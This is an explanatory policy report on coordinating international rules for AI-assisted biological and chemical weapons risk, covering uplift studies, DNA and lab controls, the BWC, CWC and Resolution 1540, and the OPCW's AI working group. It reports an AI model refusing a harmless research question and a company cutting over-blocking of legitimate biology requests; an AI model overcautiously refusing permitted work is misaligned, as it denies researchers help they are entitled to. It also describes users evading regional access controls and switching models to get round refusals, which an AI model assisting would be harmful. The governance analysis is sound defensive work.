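# International coordination on AI, biosecurity and chemical security, and how to handle states and companies that refuse to take part

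## What would an international framework have to control?

Biosecurity means protecting people, animals and crops against the misuse of living organisms and toxins, and chemical security means the same for toxic chemicals. Both rely on two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. They also rely on national laws on who may handle, sell or export dangerous materials.

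Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this arrangement. AI systems can explain laboratory methods, design proteins and propose new molecules, and people can use systems built by companies in other countries. The same abilities speed up work on vaccines and drugs, so governments mostly try to limit some uses without losing the rest. International coordination means agreement, among governments and among companies, on what developers, suppliers and laboratories must do. Some states, companies and laboratories will be holdouts, meaning that they decline to join a framework or block its adoption from inside.

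### The systems

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer plain-language questions on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, states that these models can give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, help correct laboratory errors, and supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. Much of the information is already on the internet, but the models save novices the work of finding it and putting it together.

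A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or proposes proteins, genes or genomes. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, describes a typical example, RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released in December 2025. It does the work of several earlier models, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and is free to download. Some tools now work with whole genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design 16 working viruses of a kind that infects bacteria, not people. These models can be small by AI industry standards, so a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power could miss them.

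Chemistry tools help design molecules, much as biological design tools help design proteins and genes. It can be easy to reverse such a tool's purpose. In one early demonstration that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers made trivial changes to software meant to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

An international framework would have to control automated laboratories because they act on the physical world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes "self-driving" and cloud laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. A design has no effect until someone makes and tests it. Many AI designs fail at that stage, and automated laboratories make it shorter.

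Legal definitions that separate these categories may not last. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that language-model agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) can increasingly run some protein-design workflows without help. Specialist tools used to require an expert user, but a chatbot can now sometimes fill that role, and experts can test far more designs than before.

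### Where rules can apply

Between an idea and a finished substance there are several places where a rule can take hold, and different people answer for each.

The developer of a model can test it before release, filter harmful requests and decide who gets access. Developers can also leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training material, so training data is another point of control. The large language-model companies have filters, but a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Another study in their review rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

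Even where filters exist, each company sets its own. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had cut the number of biology requests that its Fable 5 model blocks by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were legitimate. The model still blocked dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but it was one company's decision about a risk that other countries share.

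Suppliers of synthetic DNA and of chemicals can check orders and customers before shipping. Laboratories can control who works in them and on what. Most of the formal duties in the United States fall on these suppliers and laboratories. The Congressional Research Service notes that the national screening policy of November 2026 gives responsibilities to DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI models or design tools. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk research likewise does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

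The last point of control is the user, whose identity and purpose a company can try to verify. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. The Congressional Research Service adds that some users had got round the controls that keep people in certain regions off the service, and that Anthropic described them as working scientists without asserting that they meant harm. A company can see what users ask for, but it is much harder to tell what they intend, especially from another country.

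### Why one gap affects everyone

The weakest-link problem is that when people can choose among many providers, everyone's protection is only as good as the least careful provider within reach. If nine DNA suppliers check their customers and a tenth does not, a buyer with something to hide will go to the tenth. An attack would do much the same harm whichever country that supplier is in.

Users can switch between AI models in seconds. In a small test in September 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a harmless research question, about a method for preparing clinical samples, to two Claude models and four leading open-weight models. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or change it and nobody can recall it.) Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from answering, but the other five models answered. A molecular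 biologist who helped run the test scored the answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from Chinese developers, at 85% each and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%. The test cost $4.59.

One question and one grader are weak evidence of which model is better, and because the question was innocent, the test doesn't show how the same models would respond to a dangerous one. It does show that a refusal barely hinders a user who can turn to another model. It also shows that an over-cautious filter obstructs researchers with legitimate questions, which gives them a reason to prefer the model with fewer safeguards.

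When several providers offer the same service, a person can choose the one with the weakest controls. But making a weapon requires getting through every stage: knowledge, materials, equipment and laboratory work. A strong barrier at any one stage can therefore stop the attempt, provided that it holds in every country the person can reach. A framework does not need perfect control everywhere, but it needs at least one stage with no easy way round, and preferably more than one, since nobody can be sure which barrier AI will lower next. According to the Hindustan Times report, RAND, a US research organisation, similarly says that no single safeguard is enough and recommends layers of them, from limits on access to the detection of misuse.

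### How strong is the evidence of risk?

Whether any of this justifies the effort of an international agreement depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task.

Uplift is large on written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting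 the models' full benefit.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly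 and production of a common laboratory virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main measure, then, the models made no detectable difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

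But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but almost everybody failed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a gain of two and a half times. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

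The result also reflects the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA-assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. Many of the rest had failed before manual skill mattered, and the transcripts showed models giving them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

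The 41% figure calls for some caution because the people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Better advice in a transcript also doesn't show that people would get better results in a laboratory. No randomized laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public, so the most relevant question, whether these models improve laboratory results, has no direct answer.

Judgements about whether current models could help people make chemical or biological weapons come mostly from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". *CB Threat Models* (2026) summarises CB-1, the lower threshold, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with the potential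 for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic withheld the higher rating because it judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from its Mythos 5.1 model and shared several of the weaknesses that limit its value as a substitute for scarce experts.

This judgment is getting harder to make. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. An outside review by MCNAIR of the Mythos 5.1 decision noted that it depended on labour-intensive evaluations, which other laboratories or governments would find expensive to repeat.

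This is all consistent with the Hong trial, which measured beginners using older models on harmless tasks. Anthropic's ratings cover newer models and are partly precautionary. A government could not use either the trial or the ratings to determine how much more likely an attack has become.

Bengio and colleagues explain why better evidence is slow to emerge. A researcher who tested directly whether AI helps people make a weapon might break national security law or the weapons treaties, and publishing the result could help an attacker. Researchers therefore test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine, and then have to argue about how far the results apply to weapons. Much of what governments know, particularly about other states' use of AI, is classified. Companies report their tests in varying detail or withhold them. Chemical risks have had less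 attention than biological ones, so there is even less evidence to support common rules on chemistry tools.

### Rules now, or is the laboratory still the barrier?

Supporters of immediate rules accept that the evidence is incomplete but think that waiting for it is the greater risk. The signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* include scientists from the United States, China, India, Nigeria and South Korea. They expect AI to lower the barriers for malicious people and to increase the maximum possible harm by enabling pathogens worse than those in nature, perhaps within a few years. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that if very many people have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. On this view, even a modest increase in people's ability to cause harm matters because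 the models have so many users.

Sceptics reply that there is no easy way to make a biological weapon. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A textbook alone cannot teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. A would-be attacker must also obtain equipment and regulated materials, steps that Hong and colleagues left out of their trial. Transformer has found no real AI-enabled biological attack so far, which supports the sceptics. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says there that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Transformer adds that the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources.

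The sceptics' case is weaker than it was a year ago. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that bad advice caused part of the difficulty that had been put down to a lack of manual skill, and newer models give better advice. But novices still need materials and equipment, and no study here shows a chatbot helping one get past that obstacle.

Checks on DNA and chemical suppliers are useful whichever side of the dispute is right. If physical work is the main barrier, these checks protect it, and if AI is weakening that barrier, they become more important. The main disagreement is over duties on model developers, which burden legitimate researchers now in return for an uncertain amount of protection. One possible compromise is to apply these duties only when a test shows that a model has a specified capability. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence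 futures* describes a workshop where about 25 experts from government, industry and research strongly supported such "if-then" thresholds. For an international version, governments would first have to agree on the test, and at present even the companies do not share one.

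## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties apply to AI?

Governments that want common rules for AI can build on existing law. The BWC and the CWC already ban the weapons that AI might help people make, and a UN Security Council resolution requires every UN member to keep such weapons out of private hands. None of these texts mentions AI, but they define a weapon mainly by its purpose, so they cover a weapon designed with AI as fully as any other. They give much less guidance on what an AI developer should do before anyone has a harmful purpose.

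### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. The article does not list forbidden agents, so a laboratory may keep a deadly virus to develop a vaccine, but not for use in an attack. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes toxins designed by an AI system. At review conferences, held about every five years, member states have also confirmed that Article I applies to all new scientific developments.

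The article bans development but does not mention research. States have never settled where research ends and development begins, and a design that exists only on a computer is close to that boundary.

Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars states from transferring the banned items to "any recipient whatsoever". It also bars them from assisting, encouraging or inducing "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. The ban on assistance does not mention private groups. Review conferences have since declared that Article III covers recipients at every level, including subnational ones, but the text has not changed.

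Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take the measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities, including by companies and individuals, on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Governments do this with criminal law, laboratory licences and export rules. Each government decides which measures are necessary, and no inspector checks the result.

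Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. A government that cannot get access to a restricted biological design tool could cite Article X in a complaint.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

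The CWC combines a broad ban with a narrower system of checks. The ban rests on the general purpose criterion in Article II, which treats every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient used to make one) as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is lawful for treating water but counts as a chemical weapon if it is meant for a bomb. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

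The criterion extends to toxic chemicals that the CWC does not list. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died with epibatidine, a toxin originally from a frog, in his body, and that it had poisoned him. Epibatidine is not on any of the CWC's lists, but Fernando Arias, then head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under Article II, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. He added that the BWC could apply as well, since toxins come under both treaties. By the same reasoning, the ban covers a new molecule proposed by an AI system.

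The lists, called schedules, determine what companies must report and what inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively larger commercial uses. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts report to their governments, which send declarations to the OPCW every year. Its inspectors visit a selection of the sites, and for years the organisation has planned about 240 of these inspections annually.

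Under Article IX, a member can also ask another member for an explanation. The same five governments asked Russia for one in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, though no state is known to have done so.

These checks are slower and narrower than the ban. After the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, member states took until November 2019 to agree to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. AI could propose new toxic molecules much faster than that. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, a commentary by Onzila Aziz in Modern Diplomacy, points out that someone can also design a molecule on a computer anywhere, without a laboratory, which leaves nothing to declare or inspect. The CWC doesn't currently govern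 the design tools, and Aziz wants it to.

The CWC's ban on assistance is broader than the BWC's. Under Article I, a state may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, and "anyone" includes a terrorist group. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. Each state must also set criminal penalties, apply them to its nationals abroad and give other members legal help. Arias told the Executive Council that national measures include the ability to investigate an alleged chemical attack. Article XI protects peaceful exchange, as the BWC does, but the CWC restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside the treaty.

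### The duty on every UN member

A state that has ratified neither treaty, such as Israel, still has duties under Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted the resolution in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all UN members. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using such weapons, and against attempting, assisting or financing those acts.

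The resolution also requires states to control "related materials", and this requirement comes closer to covering AI than either treaty does. The term includes technology that could be used to design or produce a weapon, but only if a relevant treaty or international arrangement already covers that technology or a state has put it on its own control list. A government that has listed no AI models can therefore say that it has none to control. A Security Council committee collects states' reports on how they implement the resolution and offers help, but it has no inspectors and imposes no penalties.

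### A published model and a private group

Suppose a company in a CWC member state trains a model that plans how to make molecules, and publishes it for drug researchers to download. Two years later, a private group in another member state runs the model on its own computers and uses it to make a toxic chemical for an attack.

The group's intention makes the chemical a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. The state where the group operates must have and enforce a law against this. Because Resolution 1540 covers attempts, the police should be able to act before any chemical exists. If a member is a citizen of a third CWC state, that state's criminal law must apply to him too.

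The treaties bind states, so an AI company has no duties under them directly, but it must obey the laws its government has enacted. An employee who knew of a plan to make a weapon and helped with it could be guilty as an accomplice. A company that knew nothing of the plan, which is more likely when anyone can download its model, has probably broken no law that the treaties require. The model is not a chemical weapon under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers toxic chemicals, munitions and the equipment for using them. If the company handles no listed chemicals, it has nothing to declare.

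The company's home state must have the same criminal laws, investigate any sign that the company was involved, and help the other state's investigators. It is less clear whether the home state should have stepped in before the release. If the model had been a biological one, another government could point to the word "prevent" in Article IV of the BWC and argue that a state which let companies release such tools untested had not done what was necessary. The home state could answer that no treaty body has ever specified software testing as a necessary measure. Both positions are arguable, and the BWC has no inspection system that would force states to settle the question.

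No treaty requires the company to test the model before release, check who downloads it, keep records or report misuse. Governments also have no treaty duty to warn each other that a model on their territory has turned out to be dangerous. If the company had offered the model as an online service, it could have blocked the group and saved the evidence, but that too would have been up to the company or national law.

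### Is a model, or its advice, "assistance"?

The example assumed that the company's home state had not itself broken the ban on helping. Whether that is right depends on the meaning of "transfer" and "assist", which the drafters wrote with people and goods in mind.

On the ordinary reading of "transfer", both treaties cover transfers of physical items such as agents, toxins, weapons and equipment, but not a chatbot's answer or a file of model parameters. Many governments' export laws go further and treat technical knowledge as an export when someone sends it abroad or gives a foreigner access to it. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper cited by the OPCW's AI working group, remotely operated laboratories may involve intangible transfers of this kind as well as physical ones.

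However, export rules usually exempt information that is already public, and people disagree about whether this exemption covers open-weight models. One view is that published parameters are public information, like a journal article. The opposing view is that a model is a tool that does part of the user's work, and that the exemption was never meant for tools. Oddly, the first view means that a company selling access to one foreign customer might need a licence, while a company giving the same model to the whole world would not. A US rule of January 2025 would have taken this approach to advanced AI in general, controlling the parameters of the most powerful closed models and exempting published ones. The next administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

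"Assist" is harder to interpret, because international lawyers have long disagreed about how much a helper must know or intend. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act. The Commission's commentary seems to require that the helper also intend to facilitate the act. A developer that publishes a model after its tests show that the model gives serious help with weapons comes close to assisting whoever later misuses it if knowledge is enough, but not if intent is required. Knowing that somebody may misuse a tool is also different from knowing that a particular person plans to.

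A tailored answer from an online chatbot looks more like assistance than a published model does, because there is one recipient and a record of the request. But the company's staff may never have read the exchange, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" what its software has processed.

Even a finding against the company would not automatically be a finding against its government, because private conduct generally counts as a state's own only when the state instructs, directs or controls it. In most cases the complaint would be that the government failed to regulate the company, which would depend on what Article IV, Article VII and Resolution 1540 require. No international court has ruled on these questions for AI.

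### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW is the only treaty body that has studied AI at length. In July 2024, Arias announced a temporary working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board, the panel of experts that advises him. The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group, whose 15 members came from 14 member states and worked in universities, industry and the board itself.

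The working group held full meetings in The Hague in April and September. It held another in Shanghai in June, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so the main rivals in AI all supported the same study. Its limited scope made that easier. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by two of those involved, Hotchkiss and Mousannif, describes the analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political questions left to the Director-General and member states.

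The OPCW and China also ran a workshop in Shanghai that month for 39 participants from 28 member states. China's vice minister for industry, Zhang Yunming, called there for more exchanges on new technology within the CWC, according to MLex's *China urges global exchanges on emerging tech to bolster chemical weapons convention* (2025). The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) reports that participants worried about a widening technology divide and that the OPCW promised yearly AI training aimed at developing countries.

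The working group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March, with findings its members agreed by consensus. They found that AI can now make some of the choices in synthesis planning (working out how to make a given molecule) that once required an experienced chemist. The software also shortens the planning, but carrying out the plan still requires ingredients and equipment. Some vendors do little or nothing to check their users, and some tools can be downloaded for free and run on a private computer.

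There are two kinds of automated laboratory. Cloud laboratories take orders over the internet, while in self-driving laboratories AI also chooses the next experiment. Cloud laboratories are already in commercial use, and the group cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that run them. Self-driving laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research, but they are becoming more standardised and easier to buy.

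Both could disrupt the way governments look for weapons programmes. Investigators have traditionally watched who buys chemicals and equipment. A customer of a cloud laboratory buys neither, because the provider handles all the materials, so purchase records show only part of the activity. But the customer does leave digital records of logins, instructions and results. The working group therefore expects access controls and logging to matter more, and suggests that providers check their users and look for suspicious requests. Automated laboratories might be easier to audit than ordinary ones if their operators design them to be.

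The report makes 16 recommendations in five areas.

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring (1–2) | Keep following AI and automated laboratories, through expert meetings, technical assessments and practical exercises |
| Outreach (3–6) | Work with UN bodies and AI safety groups; keep a list of companies that offer synthesis-planning tools, especially those that do not verify users; form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; draw up signs of AI misuse for national authorities |
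| Verification (7–9) | Use AI, with human review, to process declarations; look for other inspection tasks it could improve; test it for detecting and identifying chemicals |
| Staff and training (10–14) | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors with virtual reality and simulated plants; build a secure chatbot; use AI to look for threats that the schedules miss |
| Help for member states (15–16) | Run a training programme; pair states that have advanced AI with states that are starting out |

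Half of the recommendations, numbers 7 to 14, are about how the OPCW itself could use AI. Under those that concern AI companies, the OPCW would list the companies, talk to them and raise their awareness. None would impose a duty on companies or change the treaty. According to the report, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it might contribute to certification standards for chemistry tools.

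One sign of misuse suggested in the sixth recommendation is an unusual pattern of queries on a synthesis-planning platform. Companies hold the records of those queries, and the OPCW has no right to see them. For models that people run on their own computers, there may be no records at all.

All of this is advice. When Arias presented the report on 10 March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt it, and he then had to endorse it. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) lists the board's next session as 5 to 8 May. Neither adoption nor endorsement would bind governments. Binding them would require a decision by the member states, and a new obligation on AI developers might require an amendment to the treaty.

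### How member states responded

The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, discussed new technologies in the same week. Eighteen delegations spoke, including the United States, China and Russia. The official report records a briefing and the list of speakers, but no decision.

The published statements broadly support the study but differ on what should follow. Germany was the most enthusiastic. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, its deputy representative, Korczynski (2026), welcomed the 16 recommendations and a new AI adviser post, and asked for concrete steps. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) called for continuous expert monitoring and offered further voluntary funding on the EU's behalf. Ukraine (2026) praised the group but spoke mainly about the drones that, it said, Russian forces use to drop toxic chemicals into trenches.

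India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations but did not welcome them, and wanted member states to consult on them first. It asked what they would cost and how they would affect the secretariat's priorities, and insisted that humans keep control of verification. It also stressed the articles on peaceful cooperation and promoted a voluntary scheme, endorsed at its AI summit the month before, to make AI tools easier for all countries to adopt. India was concerned that some countries would be left without the technology, a concern that also underlies Article X of the BWC.

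Later statements treat AI more as a threat, but they do not propose rules for it. In October 2026 Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting US defence official, told a London conference that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry and drones were rapidly lowering the barriers to chemical weapons, and called for closer work with industry, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. That month Britain asked states to update verification for new technology, including through the CWC's 2028 review conference, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In November it warned the annual conference of all members that AI could change "the nature and prevalence of the threat", but it named Russia as the gravest threat to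 the treaty in the same speech, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Accusations against a member state are likely to take diplomats' time away from AI, and they make it harder for members to agree on anything new.

### Inspectors in The Hague, a small office in Geneva

The CWC at least has an organisation, the OPCW, that could take on new work. The OPCW has several hundred staff, its own technical centre and a network of designated laboratories. In Syria, between March 2025 and March 2026, its inspectors visited 20 locations, interviewed people from the former government's weapons programme, collected 19 samples and received more than 50,000 pages of documents.

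Syria is another example of these limits. Of 26 open questions about the country's declarations since 2014, only seven had been resolved by March 2026. When inspectors reached a military base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 suspect gas cylinders, the cylinders were gone, reportedly taken to a scrapyard. The secretariat also often has to wait for governments to act. Arias told the Council that he had no authority to start his own investigation into the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan.

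The BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva, began in 2007 with three staff, and in 2022 member states agreed to add a fourth post. The unit organises meetings, helps countries with their national laws and collects yearly reports in which states describe their laboratories and outbreaks, though many states do not send one. It cannot inspect a laboratory or check whether a report is true. The BWC also has no scientific advisory board to produce a study like the OPCW's.

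Scientists have tried out a possible design for such a board. On 27 and 28 February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science and medicine, held a simulated meeting in Trieste, Italy, with the US National Academies. The Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes the exercise. It tested a two-stage design that BWC members were discussing, in which experts from every member state first debate a topic and a smaller group then studies it. The organisers had run the first, open stage online in November 2023. In Trieste, 38 participants from 32 countries played the smaller group, with AI as their subject. They heard three briefings, discussed in two groups how AI might help or harm security and cooperation, and then agreed a record of the discussion.

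The participants considered language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the BWC, and singled out AI-assisted protein design as an immediate concern. They suggested a working group on it and a plain guide to AI for member states. They also discussed the conflict between Articles III and X. Cautious limits on access might reduce the risk, but other countries could see them as a restriction on cooperation. The participants found it harder to define a biological weapon when AI is involved. They described AI as an enabling tool, not a weapon component in the traditional sense, which makes it difficult to judge someone's intent from the technology alone.

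The organisers judged their own trial a success and gave much of the credit to the academies' standing as neutral hosts. The trial was easier than a real board's work would be, because the participants were invited experts who would not be quoted by name. They also did not attempt any recommendations, which governments would be most likely to disagree about. A permanent board would need the consent of every state in the BWC's negotiations.

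## Why is agreement so hard under the Biological Weapons Convention?

Only eight states remained outside the BWC after Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The holdouts that matter most are therefore members. They can keep the BWC without inspectors or a scientific board because members decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting.

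### The protocol of 2001

In the 1990s, members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would have given the BWC a system of checks. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and accepted visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. A new organisation, comparable to the OPCW, would have run the system.

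The Bush administration rejected the draft after seven years of negotiation, as Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* recounts. US officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put company secrets and defence research at risk. Several other delegations wanted to continue without the United States. But the Ad Hoc Group required consensus, and CBW Events attributes the group's end to that rule.

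Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports a growing belief among BWC experts that true verification may be impossible, because the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also produce a weapon. Biology is also harder to check than chemistry. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes a factory declared with the tonnes in its tanks, but measuring quantities is much less useful to a biological inspector because a small, legal sample of a bacterium can grow into a large stock.

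### A working group with seven topics

Members made no progress on verification for the next 21 years. In December 2022, the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the US government welcomed the outcome, although the final document lacked some improvements the US had proposed. In the last week of the conference, negotiators had kept cutting detail from the text on scientific review until everyone could accept it.

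The group received 60 working days over four years to recommend measures on seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance for peaceful uses, under Article X
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- preparing for a biological attack and helping its victims, under Article VII
- organisation, staff and money

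It must also design two new bodies, one to review science and one to support cooperation. The promise of a cooperation body was essential to the 2022 deal, and some delegations insist that the two bodies have equal prominence. They have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

The science body would have much the same two-stage design that the InterAcademy Partnership tried out in Trieste. Its smaller group, the Reporting Committee, would have up to 25 members, nominated by governments but serving as individuals. Temporary groups could study single topics, and AI would be an obvious candidate. Member states would receive a report every year, whereas they now review science briefly every five years.

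Delegations disagree about how freely the experts could speak. Some want the body to issue only consensus reports, though many of them would accept a report that sets out the experts' differing views. That compromise matters for AI because a panel drawn from rival countries might otherwise publish only what nobody disputes. Iran has also argued that the BWC should leave aside any biological development with a significant chemical aspect, because the CWC covers it. CBW Events points out that if the CWC's members reasoned the same way about biology, neither treaty would deal with work that spans both fields. AI-designed toxins could fall into that gap.

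Even if members adopted the whole package, it would put no duty on AI developers. It would create the two bodies, enlarge the BWC's small office and start a new round of talks on verification, with about 20 meeting days a year. It would cost members two to three times the current budget.

### Agreement in green and yellow

The working group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has tried to build a final report one paragraph at a time. His staff colour draft text green if members have approved it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have approved it only in informal talks. Wording that a delegation has proposed but others have not accepted stays in square brackets.

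About half of the draft was green in December 2025. By 18 August 2026, 90.6% was green, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The BWC's office reported 93.5% at the end of that month, but its count included yellow text, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

All of this approval is provisional, and no state has to stand by anything it accepted unless members adopt the whole report. The percentage is also a poor measure of how near they are to a deal, because negotiators settle the easy paragraphs first. Meyer said in February that what remained "may be the most difficult parts".

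Even the yellow text is not settled. When Meyer asked the meeting on 17 August to confirm it, one delegation objected to the first paragraph, and others then objected to later ones. Meyer asked diplomats why they had accepted wording in informal talks and then refused it in the hall. He closed the meeting early and told everyone to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

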